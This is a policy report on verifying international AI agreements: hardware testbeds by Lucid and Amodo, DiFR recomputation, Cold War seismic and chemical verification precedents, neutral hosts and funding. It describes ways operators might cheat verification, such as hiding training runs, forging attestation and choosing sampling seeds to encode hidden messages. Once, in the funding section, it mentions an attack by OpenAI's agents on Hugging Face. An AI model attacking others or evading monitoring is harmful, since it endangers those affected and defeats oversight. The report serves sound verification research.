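The institute decides which attacks to try, and Lucid does not review the plan in advance. This is the most valuable feature of the project, because a builder that knew the plan could strengthen its equipment against those attacks and neglect the rest. The results would then make the equipment look more secure than it is.

Lucid does know the general categories of attack, since it has published them. The red team will try to replace the memory chip that holds a server's start-up software, or get at the hardware through its debugging connectors. It will forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes, flood the equipment with traffic and tamper with it physically. It will also look for secrets that leak through side effects such as timing. Most of the list concerns cheating by the operator, and only the last item clearly concerns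 spying by the verifier, so the institute may want the team to spend more time testing for spying than the list implies.

The institute both runs the cluster and controls the attacks on it. By the standards set out at the start, that puts two or three jobs in one body, but here the combination has a benefit. Under a real agreement, the operator would be the party with a motive to cheat, and it would have physical access to the machines. The institute's staff can attack from the same position. However, their users' jobs run on the same machines, so they may hesitate to try anything that could cause a crash. Reserving one of the two servers for the riskier attacks would help.

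The publication rules should come before testing, while neither organisation knows whom the results will embarrass. After a failed test, Lucid would have a commercial reason to call the attack unrealistic, and the institute might prefer not to publicise a vulnerability in its own cluster. Lucid says that the results will come out either way, but it plans to release the publication protocol at the end of the project. It should release the protocol at the beginning, so that outsiders can see who can delay or edit a report and still have time to object.

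Lucid applies a simpler version of the same rule at a second site, in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* gives researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre if they promise to publish what they learn. The site has no large cluster, and Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips there, so it suits trials of cabling, access control and physical inspection, but not attempts to tell training from inference across a whole cluster.

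Lucid's account of the European testbed doesn't name the institute, its country or the government that funds it. There may be a good reason, such as not wanting to attract hackers before the equipment works. But without these details, outsiders can't check whether the institute has a record of publishing awkward findings or whether a foreign engineer could enter the building. The account also gives targets but no results.

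### Amodo's rack in Sheffield

Amodo's pilot tests the claim that a rack does only inference. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's original output with a re-run when the two may differ slightly for legitimate reasons.

DiFR relies on how a language model chooses its words. The model computes a score, *z*, for every possible next token. The software then adds a random number, *g*, to each score and picks the token with the highest total, *z* + *g*. It generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce every *g* exactly. The verifier re-runs the model on the same prompt and should get the same token.

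Rounding differences change the scores only slightly, so they change the winner only when two tokens almost tie. If the verifier's scores are 5.01 for one token and 5.00 for another, an honest operator could easily have output the second. If the scores are 5.0 and 2.0, it could not have, and many such mismatches would suggest that the operator used a different model or altered the output. The operator must also fix the seeds in advance, so that it can't try many seeds for each reply and keep the ones that encode a hidden message.

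The verifier picks what to re-run from the traffic the taps record, so this test of individual replies also helps check the claim about training. A reply to a customer should be reproducible from the prompt, the seed and the declared model, but a file of new model weights will not be. An operator who sent out such a file would therefore risk the verifier picking it and failing to reproduce it.

Training whose results never leave the rack could still go undetected. Passing the DiFR test alone would show that a rack's sampled replies were genuine, but not that the rack did no training. Amodo also works on power analysis and memory wipes, which could help with this problem.

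Milton said in August 2026 that Amodo was still building the pilot. Amodo has published measurements for some components, including the slow memory wipe mentioned earlier, but no result for the whole system. It also has not named an outside red team. Milton's invitation to AISI to review the pilot and perhaps attack it suggests that Amodo did not have one then.

It is also not public who pays for the rack. Amodo Design's job advertisement, *AI Verification*, describes the company's partners as startups, universities, governments and philanthropists, but doesn't connect any of them to the rack. Amodo should name the funder before it publishes results, because how suspicious readers should be depends on whether an AI developer or a foundation paid for the pilot.

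### What outsiders have added

Amodo has also described Lucid's testbed, but its article is not independent confirmation because it presents the two companies' work as a shared effort. The article calls the testbed operational, whereas Lucid writes of "building and operating" it and asks for suggestions as the project gets going. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August 2026, describes a small group of engineers developing the technology. Press attention may bring in money and recruits, but finding out whether the equipment detects cheating requires a technical test.

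The most detailed outside work is *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project that rebuilds parts of the scheme in software, including DiFR. In one demonstration, a simulated device hides a training step among legitimate inference jobs. The checker has about a 46% chance of catching the device in each period. The chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.54^10, or about 0.2%, so the checker would almost certainly catch an operator that kept cheating. In the reported run, the checker caught the device in the third period.

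However, the jobs in this demonstration are synthetic, as *Fides* states. The software does not read traffic from real chips, and its method for telling training from inference is not designed to withstand a clever opponent. The project also leaves out six tasks that require an actual rack, because they are entirely physical. These include installing the taps, shielding the equipment against leaks and inspecting the building.

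They are also behind schedule, by Amodo's own assessment. According to Lucid's summary of it, the algorithms have progressed well, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working installation has not. The security of the machines that re-run the work, the reporting of results, the installation of taps and the physical audits are all "not on track", and attacks on recomputation had not started. Amodo deserves some credit for publishing such a poor assessment of a field in which it works.

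### Two ways to divide the work

The companies have split the jobs inside "organiser" quite differently.

| Job | Lucid Computing's testbed | Amodo's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Host | European research institute, unnamed | Amodo, in Sheffield |
| Funder | A government funds the institute; Lucid's own funder is not stated | Not stated |
| Builder | Lucid | Amodo |
| Test plan | The institute | Apparently Amodo |
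| Red team | Under the institute's authority | None named |
| Publication | Rules agreed before testing | No rules announced |

Amodo's arrangement is reasonable for a prototype. Engineers who are still finding out whether a tap drops data need to change it quickly, without consulting a committee, and an elaborate attack on half-finished equipment would mostly reveal faults they already know about. The arrangement becomes a problem once Amodo wants anyone to rely on the result, and somebody else then has to take over the test plan.

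Lucid's institute would be a natural candidate to host pilots. Lucid already plans to build its own recomputation prototypes and have red teams attack them in its partners' clusters. Amodo could send a copy of its taps to the same place, under the same publication rules, and learn more than it would from another year of testing them itself.

Small companies have been quicker than governments to set up equipment. Britain and Norway took almost two years to reach their first exercise and more than five to measure plutonium, while Lucid plans to build a system and have it attacked within 18 months. The comparison favours Lucid, since 18 months is only a plan and an H100 is much easier to obtain than plutonium. But a company can buy parts, abandon a bad design and publish the drawings without waiting for approval from a minister or a classification office. This makes a visible difference because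 the field is so small. Milton counts fewer than three projects worldwide with more than five full-time staff, and estimates that a total of less than £15 million has been spent so far on technical verification for international agreements.

A company also has equipment to sell. Milton argues that verification equipment may one day go into every AI data centre in the world and that its suppliers could become very valuable. He offers this as a reason for Britain to invest, but it is equally a reason not to let suppliers evaluate their own equipment. A startup could also run out of money partway through a test, so the host should have the right to keep the equipment and finish the test.

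### A larger data centre, a rival and a state attacker

A frontier data centre has far more than sixteen chips, and Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices needed in the data path and proving that each was installed properly. The cost depends heavily on where the devices go. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Tapping the traffic inside it is harder and would probably have to be introduced in stages. Neither company's equipment can provide any information about chips that an operator never declared.

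Even a successful pilot would not show that a rival government accepts the host. Neither company has announced any Chinese participants, and a Chinese official can hardly judge an institute without knowing which country it is in. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a broader objection to a proposed US-China slowdown that relies on the same taps and recomputation as Amodo. The two states would still have to trust the inspectors, the rules for classifying workloads, the body that settles disputes and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. They would also have to keep accepting the agreement as their relative power changed. Friedman is right that machines can't settle these matters, but a pilot could let both sides practise some of them, such as classifying workloads.

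There is also no evidence yet of how the equipment would hold up against a state-level attacker. Lucid concedes that its first system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". If Lucid's equipment survives testing, the public will know only that one team failed to break it in the time available.

A failure would be much more informative. If a red team with only a few months and two servers can hide a training run, an intelligence agency can too, and engineers will know what to fix before anyone writes the design into an agreement. Lucid's publication rules should therefore set a deadline for reporting a successful attack, like the 90 days suggested for Nvidia.

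## Neutral states as hosts: Nordic and Swiss precedents, Switzerland and Singapore today

In 1966 Sweden's foreign ministry invited seismologists from several countries, including Japan, India, Australia and Canada, to a conference on detecting secret nuclear tests. According to *Swedish Disarmament Bid*, a newspaper report from that year, the ministry wanted to start a "detection club" and find a system good enough to make on-site inspections unnecessary. Nobody ever found such a system, but over the next 30 years smaller states did much of the technical preparation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their record is the best evidence on whether a country outside the rivalry should host an AI pilot.

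### A Swedish chairman and three worldwide trials

After experts on detecting nuclear tests met in Geneva in July 1973, two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group, which included the United States, the Soviet Union and allies of both, elected a Swedish chairman, Ulf Ericsson, and a Norwegian scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal.

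The group had to design a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions. By March 1978 it had settled on a basic plan of stations, a data exchange system and international data centres. The treaty's monitoring system built on this plan. In the 1978 version, stations would routinely send a short description of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. Under the treaty, the main stations send full recordings continuously. The network taps described earlier are closer to the 1978 version, since the verifier receives hashes of all the data but checks only a sample of it.

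The group then tested the plan in three large trials.

| Trial | Participants | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Short descriptions | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Descriptions and some recordings | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 133 stations, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | Arlington |

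Politics, as well as technology, held the group back. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet Union wanted to move in small steps until July 1986, when its ambassador suggested exchanging full recordings. The group exchanged full recordings in the 1991 trial, and concluded from the trial that the final system should have a single data centre.

The United States offered to host that centre, and the group accepted. Each country paid for its own part in the last trial, but the United States paid for the centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The United States later gave the software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

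So a neutral country chaired the group while one of the rivals ran the most important building, which suggests that a host doesn't have to be neutral to be trusted. But by 1995 the experts had worked together for almost 20 years, and Moscow had run its own data centre in both earlier trials. About ten foreign specialists also worked at the Arlington centre for a time.

Sweden's main contribution was continuity. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that the group had only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas international bodies normally rotate the chair. He was the second chairman, so he has some reason to value long chairmanships, but the group's results support his view.

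The trials also influenced the treaty's contents. Its list of 50 main seismic stations came largely from the last trial. Negotiators left out satellites, partly because of their cost and partly because few countries had shared what they knew about them. A host that tests only one AI verification method could narrow a later agreement in the same way.

### NORSAR and the American money

Norway was a founding member of NATO, so its seismological institute, NORSAR, was never neutral. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, now called DARPA, paid to build and run NORSAR's first large array of seismometers because Norway's rock was well suited to recording Soviet explosions. A 1968 agreement between the Norwegian and US governments allowed the data to be shared openly.

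An array works because a seismic wave reaches its sensors in a predictable order, while background noise is mostly random. Analysts shift the recordings in time so that the signals line up, then add them together. With 25 sensors and fully independent noise, the signal grows 25-fold but the noise only fivefold.

In 1976 ARPA announced that it would shrink the original array, which was 110 kilometres across. NORSAR's staff used some of the remaining instruments to test a much smaller one, and found that a few sensors within two kilometres of one another could locate many events about as well as the whole Nordic network. A 25-sensor version called NORESS opened in 1985 and became the model for stations in other countries. Chinese experts visited it in 1986 and Soviet experts in 1987. A Norwegian diplomat heard one of the Soviet visitors, Viktor Mikhailov, tell his colleagues that it was "amazing".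 Mikhailov led the Soviet technical team in the Joint Verification Experiment a year later.

During that experiment, NORSAR could estimate yields from outside both countries. NORESS recorded magnitudes of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, the Soviet explosion's waves were roughly 60 times larger, although the yields were similar. NORSAR's scientists had already found that a different kind of seismic wave gave steadier results across the Soviet test site. By that measure, the Soviet explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Ringdal and colleagues believe this helped to end the dispute over Soviet compliance. They all worked at NORSAR, but they published the method and its results for 100 presumed Soviet tests.

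AI verification instruments could mislead in a similar way. Readings from a power meter calibrated on Nvidia chips might make ordinary inference on Huawei chips look like training. A host outside the US and China could run the same jobs on both kinds of rack and measure the difference, which would be hard to do in either country.

NORSAR's dependence on the United States became a problem when American funding fell in the 1990s. Norway's foreign ministry rejected a request for 10 million kroner a year, then supported NORSAR through a programme on nuclear safety in the far north, starting with 2.1 million kroner in 1995.

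### Finland's comparison tests

To enforce a ban on chemical weapons, inspectors need laboratories that can identify a nerve agent in a sample of soil or paint, and other governments have to believe the result. Finland started a research project on this in 1973. The University of Helsinki, which hosted the project, says it was the first of its kind outside the military and that its value lay in its openness. Between 1977 and 1994 the project published 22 volumes of methods and reference data at the disarmament talks in Geneva, according to the *Blue Book* of VERIFIN, the institute that took over the project in 1994.

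From 1989 Finland coordinated yearly round-robin tests, in which many laboratories analyse matching samples and compare their results. A Dutch laboratory, TNO, prepared the samples for the third test and sent them to 16 laboratories in 14 countries. The final report, the Conference on Disarmament's *International Interlaboratory Comparison (Round-Robin) Test for the Verification of Chemical Disarmament*, gives the number of countries as 15 and describes the samples as imitations of ones from a military facility. Because TNO knew what the samples contained, the organisers could tell which answers were wrong, not just that laboratories disagreed.

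Switzerland's part in these tests is less well documented. The experts discussed the results of the second round in March 1991 in Spiez, where the Swiss government has its laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At that meeting, TNO volunteered to prepare the next samples. Switzerland provided a meeting place, but Finland coordinated the tests and a laboratory in a NATO country made the samples.

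The organisation being set up under the treaty gradually took over the testing. Its preparatory secretariat ran a new series of tests, starting with the one described in *Interlaboratory comparison test coordinated by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*. By 1998 the permanent Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was running official proficiency tests with help from TNO and VERIFIN.

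Finland's foreign ministry at first provided all of VERIFIN's money and still provides most of it, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual*. VERIFIN lists a senior ministry official as chairman of its board. By the standards set out earlier, this gives the funder too much control. Comparison tests reduce the danger, because outsiders can check a laboratory's answers against known samples no matter who pays its staff.

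VERIFIN also trained the people who would use its methods. Erkki Tuomioja, then Finland's foreign minister, said in 2013 that participants from 133 countries had attended its courses. A later course brought in chemists from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Malaysia (OPCW, 2022).

A round robin would suit AI verification well. One institute could record a rack's network traffic and power use in ten separate sessions, hide a training run in some of them, and send the same recordings to laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere. Each laboratory would say which sessions included training. A laboratory that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Engineers would not need visas, and if the sessions used an open-weight model, the recordings would contain no company secrets. The test would not cover physical tampering, but it could start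 long before anyone agreed on a site.

### Neutrality or skill?

During the Cold War, Sweden and Finland belonged to neither military alliance. Norway and the Netherlands belonged to NATO, yet the experts accepted a Norwegian as scientific secretary and samples from a Dutch laboratory. Neutrality therefore seems to have mattered more for chairing and convening, where a biased person could do harm that would be hard to prove, than for measurement, which other laboratories could check.

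Building the skill took a long time, with sixteen years between the start of the Finnish project and the first round robin. Sweden and Finland have since joined NATO, so a government that wants a country outside the alliance to fill their role has to look elsewhere.

### Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Milton's call to put verification on the agenda shows that a British supplier wants it there, but does not show that Switzerland does. Still, American and Chinese officials have met in Geneva to discuss AI before, in 2024.

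The country also has suitable machines. Alps, the national research supercomputer in Lugano, has more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used it to train Apertus, an open model whose weights, training data and code are all public. If a pilot's red team hid a short stretch of Apertus training among inference jobs, everyone could later examine exactly what it had done. EPFL also helped build FlashProve, the system for proving which model produced a reply.

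A summit lasts a few days, and Dahlman warns that occasional meetings and publications cannot achieve much in verification. It matters more whether the Swiss government would let American and Chinese engineers attach taps to a rack and return to it over many months. A separate rack would be better than part of Alps, where sabotage could disrupt the work of scientific users.

Singapore has more experience of bringing the researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where scientists from American AI companies and universities met colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and agreed on research priorities for AI safety. Singapore is also the only candidate in this section to have run a test in which both the evaluators and the company protected real secrets. Its AI Safety Institute ran that test, described earlier, with Google in 2026.

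The United States and China would both have doubts about Singapore. Megaspeed, the company in the American smuggling investigation, is Singaporean. Chinese engineers may be wary because the 2026 test ran on Google's cloud and Singapore belongs to the network of national AI institutes that China has not joined. Neither problem rules Singapore out, but its government would need to put strict export checks on the rack and give both sides the same access to it.

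An AI pilot needs a specific offer like the one Norway made in 1978. Its foreign minister, Knut Frydenlund, told the United Nations that Norway would make NORSAR's large array available as a monitoring station if states agreed on a test ban, so negotiators knew which facility they could have and on what condition. The closest equivalent in AI is the British-Norwegian statement of November 2026, which mentions shared computing but is an agreement between two allies.

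### Where a shared data centre could stand

A neutral country might eventually host more than a single rack. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that depends on a "mutually verified data center", which would process sensitive data and reveal only the agreed results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Harack and his co-author Robert Trager took part in the discussion behind the UN brief, so the two proposals are not independent.

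Cankaya's sealed room, described in the section on Nvidia, does a similar job inside the operator's own facility. An American company could keep its model at home, but Chinese staff would have to help watch a room in the United States, and American staff would have to do the same in China. A centre in Geneva or Singapore would give both sides equal access, but a company would have to send its weights abroad and trust the centre's guards for its work to be re-run there.

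That trade-off hardly matters for a pilot with an open-weight model, because there are no secret weights to steal. A neutral site is therefore easiest to justify for early trials, and the partners could use what they learn to decide whether secret models should ever go there.

The host country's law applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A local court could order a search, or customs officers could stop an inspector from taking a tap home for examination. International organisations usually solve such problems with a headquarters agreement, which bars the host's police from entering without permission. A pilot could begin more simply, with the host promising to grant both teams visas, let either side take away parts it had selected for inspection, and keep its own officials out of the room unless both teams were present. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure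 away from sensitive sites where possible, which favours a university campus over a building that the host's intelligence service uses.

The chips are harder to make neutral. Alps runs on Nvidia hardware, and a Singaporean rack probably would too. American export rules can still apply to these chips abroad, so the US government might object to Chinese visitors or delay spare parts. A Chinese official could fairly say that the host's neutrality depends on American permission.

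Cankaya's two sets of checking computers, one trusted by each side, would answer this objection. The host would supply only the building, power, guards and cables, so nobody would have to trust its chips. The rack being checked can contain American chips, and a second rack can contain Huawei's. Given the Commerce Department's warning about Ascend chips, the host should get Washington's written permission before it installs the Huawei rack. It should also store spare parts before the trial begins. The United States could still stop the pilot, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

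### A host without a great power's attackers

Switzerland and Singapore have good engineers, but neither is likely to match the offensive skills of the American or Chinese intelligence services. So if the host's red team fails to break a tap, that should do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments.

The host doesn't need to supply the strongest attackers, though, if each rival attacks its own copies of the equipment at home. It needs enough skill to run the rack, plant violations and notice tampering. It also has to work out why the American and Chinese computers produce different results whenever that happens, because otherwise it will have to take one rival's word for it. Round robins would be a cheap way to find out whether a candidate has the necessary staff before anyone ships a rack to it.

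### Why the United States and China might not want a third country

The two governments may prefer to leave everyone else out, as in the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment without a third country in charge. A bilateral pilot today would expose secrets to fewer people, and the two sides would not have to wait for a Swiss ministry or a Singaporean regulator.

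During the Cold War, however, direct talks and wider technical work went on at the same time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a full test ban from 1976 to 1979 but failed to agree. The Group of Scientific Experts, founded in 1976, kept working until 1996, so when a ban became politically possible, negotiators had a tested design and people who knew how to run it. A small pilot in Geneva could prepare for an American-Chinese agreement in the same way, at little cost to either government.

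A third country that hosts a pilot can't force a great power to stay in it. NORSAR and a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula began exchanging seismic data in 1992, but new Russian regulations stopped the flow of recordings to Norway in September 2020. The host of an AI pilot should therefore give every participant a full copy of the data throughout the trial, so that the others still have the evidence if one leaves.

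### An international sponsor

The Group of Scientific Experts got its mandate from the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and reported to it. The conference also approved the plan for the second large trial, according to a progress report it received. National institutes did most of the work. Dahlman thinks the formal link made it easier for governments to send experts and spend money, and it did not commit them to negotiating a treaty. A Chinese ministry might likewise find it easier to send engineers to a trial with a United Nations mandate than to one run by an American consortium.

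The drawback is that one or two members can often block a decision. In 1996 a few countries, including India, stopped the conference from adopting the final text of the test-ban treaty. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. An AI pilot under a similar body would need a rule from the start that no member can hold back the results.

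A sponsor could also avoid some disputes by declining to pass judgement. Under the test-ban treaty, the data centre lists the events it detects and flags those that don't look natural, but member states decide whether anyone has cheated. An AI body could similarly publish the number of mismatches and leave accusations to governments, which great powers would probably find easier to accept. Countries without experts of their own would benefit less unless somebody trained their staff, as VERIFIN did for chemists.

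In a brief that does not represent the UN's official position, the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a "designated international body" that developers might notify before large training runs. It also sees verification built into chips as attractive where the parties can't find an outsider they all trust. However, the parties would still have to trust whoever made the chips. The brief reports that experts disagree widely about whether such hardware could work between states. The most optimistic think it would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

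Finland started the chemical weapons tests with whichever laboratories were willing, and an international organisation took over once the format worked. The same order would probably work better for AI than having a UN body approve the first trial, because diplomats could spend years negotiating the body's membership before anyone installed a tap. A Swiss or Singaporean institute could instead send out its first set of recordings in 2027, publish the scores, and use the Geneva summit to recruit more laboratories for the next round.

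## Who should pay, and on what terms

A national institute could probably send out test recordings on its ordinary budget, but a rack, a red team and two years of salaries need a dedicated funder. AI verification has had few such funders.

### What the field has cost so far

Milton puts total spending on technical verification for international agreements at under £15 million and thinks it could be as low as £5–10 million. He estimates that a £10 million project would immediately put Britain at the front of the field. His company might win some of that money, so his figures need checking against someone else's.

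Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million of funding in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, and expected another $2–10 million in 2025. A FlexHEG is a secure processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that can enforce rules on what the chip does. The two-year total is $6–14 million, or about £5–11 million at $1.30 to the pound. That fits Milton's estimate but only loosely confirms it, because the 2025 figure was a forecast and the two estimates don't cover quite the same research.

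No funder seems to have announced a large grant specifically for AI verification between August and early December 2026.

The RAND estimates cited earlier, which start at $37 million, are a poor guide to the cost of a verification pilot because they are for security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility with restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A verification pilot, by contrast, has to let in foreign engineers and their instruments. RAND also says that its facility needs only proven technology, whereas engineers still have to invent some of the verification equipment.

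### Defence research agencies and Project Vela

The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to build complete verification prototypes, and cites the agency's Project Vela as the precedent. Vela began in 1959, four years before diplomats signed the partial test ban, to find ways of detecting nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. The agency, then called ARPA, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it during the 1960s, far more than anyone has spent on AI verification.

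The money bought working equipment on time. The first two Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect, and the project equipped about 120 seismic stations around the world with standard instruments. It also paid for an experiment in hiding nuclear tests. In 1964 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb in a Mississippi salt dome, and two years later it exploded a smaller one in the cavity left by the first. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so negotiators learned how much a country could muffle a test this way.

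Vela was partly open. Researchers in many countries could get copies of the standard stations' recordings, which helped seismology a great deal. But the satellites were military, and much of their data stayed secret. In September 1979 one of them saw a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably wasn't from a nuclear explosion, but other government analysts disagreed, and specialists still argue about it without access to all the evidence.

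DARPA could pay for engineers and prototypes on a scale few other funders would consider. It can also move fairly quickly by using the flexible contracts Kraprayoon recommends, which avoid some of the normal procurement rules. But Chinese engineers will be suspicious of a device the Pentagon paid for. ARPA's support for NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic array, suggests that open data can reduce this suspicion, since both Soviet and Chinese experts visited it. DARPA is therefore a reasonable funder for components with published designs, but it should not pay the people who judge whether those components work.

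### Science funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is less of a problem for foreign participants, because the researchers it funds normally publish. Its EAGER and RAPID programmes make small grants quickly. Kraprayoon cites a finding that more than 10% of the projects under an earlier programme of this kind led to transformative results. An EAGER or RAPID grant could pay for a study of rounding differences but not for a rack.

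For larger sums, the Institute for Progress points to the NSF's X-Labs initiative, which supports organisations working on problems that universities and companies struggle to solve. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion for it over ten years, so Congress would not have to approve new money. But verification would have to compete with other scientific fields for a share.

Britain's ARIA has a £59 million programme, about four times Milton's upper estimate for all spending on AI verification, but it works on a different kind of verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes tools for proving mathematically that software or a control system meets its specification. Such a proof would not show which computations a rack of chips had run. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, has worked on hardware guarantees and on safety claims between parties that distrust each other, so the joint grant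 round with AISI that Milton suggests is plausible.

ARIA's recent history also shows the risk of relying on a later funding round. AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved the programme towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second round of funding for projects in areas such as supply chains. Existing projects could finish, and the change may well have been sensible. But a verification pilot that had bought its rack with first-round money and planned to pay its red team from the second round would have been unable to test the rack as planned.

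### Philanthropy and prizes

Philanthropists have the money and can spend it quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, forecasts that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, will give about $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. Milton estimates that total spending on AI verification so far equals about 2% of that. Many of the digest's figures are best guesses, but there would be plenty of money for one rack even if they were far too high. Manifund, a much smaller platform than Coefficient Giving, can approve a grant within days.

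Some of this money comes with aims that could put off a Chinese participant. Baker and colleagues' forecast for 2025 matches the budget of *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and says its 2025 grants helped get this field going. The call covers verification of international agreements, but also the enforcement of American export controls, including chips that would slow down without a valid licence. A Chinese official could fairly ask which purpose a Longview-funded tap was for, so the pilot's grant agreement should exclude export enforcement.

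The call also requires anyone who attacks a new device to work closely with its builders. That makes sense for early research, when the builders need to understand each flaw. In a pilot, the same requirement would undo the separation that Lucid's host institute provides.

Donors may also have a financial interest in the results. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Stan also reports that up to $40 billion a year in future giving depends on two stock-market listings. A donor whose fortune consists of shares in an AI company could lose money if a pilot finds that the company made a false claim. Most donors would probably accept that loss, but a rival government has no reason to assume they would. The pilot should publish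 its donors' large holdings in AI companies.

Philanthropists could also fund prizes. A prize suits a problem with a clear goal and no obvious best team, because the funder pays only for success. The Institute for Progress cites the ZPrize competitions, which gave out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best was 150 times. Gains in the average range would cut FlashProve's overhead from 72 times what it takes to generate a reply to between 6 and 31 times. This estimate is rough because FlashProve may already use some of the same improvements.

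A prize for telling training from inference should go only to methods that still work when someone deliberately disguises the workload, because early evidence suggests the task is easy when nobody is hiding anything. The institute's contest under mock agreements, described earlier, would also reward teams that caught cheating.

Prizes can't replace a pilot's regular funding. They don't pay anyone to keep a rack running for two years, and engineers who need a steady income may not want to work for the chance of winning a prize.

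### AI developers and chip vendors

AI companies have commercial reasons to support verification. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that developers want to make credible claims about their models without revealing their methods, and that data-centre operators want to prove that they keep customers' work confidential. Both claims help to sell a product, but companies have less reason to pay for checks that could reveal that a rack was secretly used to train a model.

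Much of what companies offer is computing time. In October 2026, NVIDIA promised to donate computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which researchers will get through NVIDIA's cloud partners. Cloud access would help researchers develop recomputation software or measure rounding differences, but a customer who rents chips remotely can't open the rack, fit a tap or remove a part for inspection.

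The dollar values of such gifts also need checking. In the same month, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to an American programme for using AI in science. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the pledges were credits and tools, and that the White House did not explain how it valued them or when the companies would deliver them. A pilot should value donated computing in its accounts at the price it would otherwise have paid, and leave out any computing it has no use for.

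Shares could eventually provide much larger sums. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, which would make those shares worth almost $50 billion. But the fund would be part of the company, which had not yet explained who would choose the recipients. Until somebody outside Anthropic chooses them, a pilot should treat the fund's money as Anthropic's.

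The same problem has come up with the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody has settled who should pay them. The obvious bad precedent is the credit-rating industry, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say this arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

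### The parties themselves

Governments that want to check each other could also split the cost, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. For an AI pilot, each government should pay for anything it has to trust, including the computers it uses for checking and the experts it hires to attack the system. They can share the cost of the building and cables. This arrangement creates the least suspicion, since neither side relies on experts paid by the other.

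Joint funding by the two governments is also likely to be the slowest option. Both would have to find the money, and either could stop the pilot by withholding its share. Congress might also object. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special approval. A foundation or a neutral state could pay for the first year while the governments decided whether to join, as long as they could still change the design when they did.

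### Keeping the money away from the result

A pooled fund makes it harder for any one donor to exert pressure. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, is a working example. It started with over £15 million in July 2025, according to *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists other backers, including Anthropic, ARIA, charitable foundations, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

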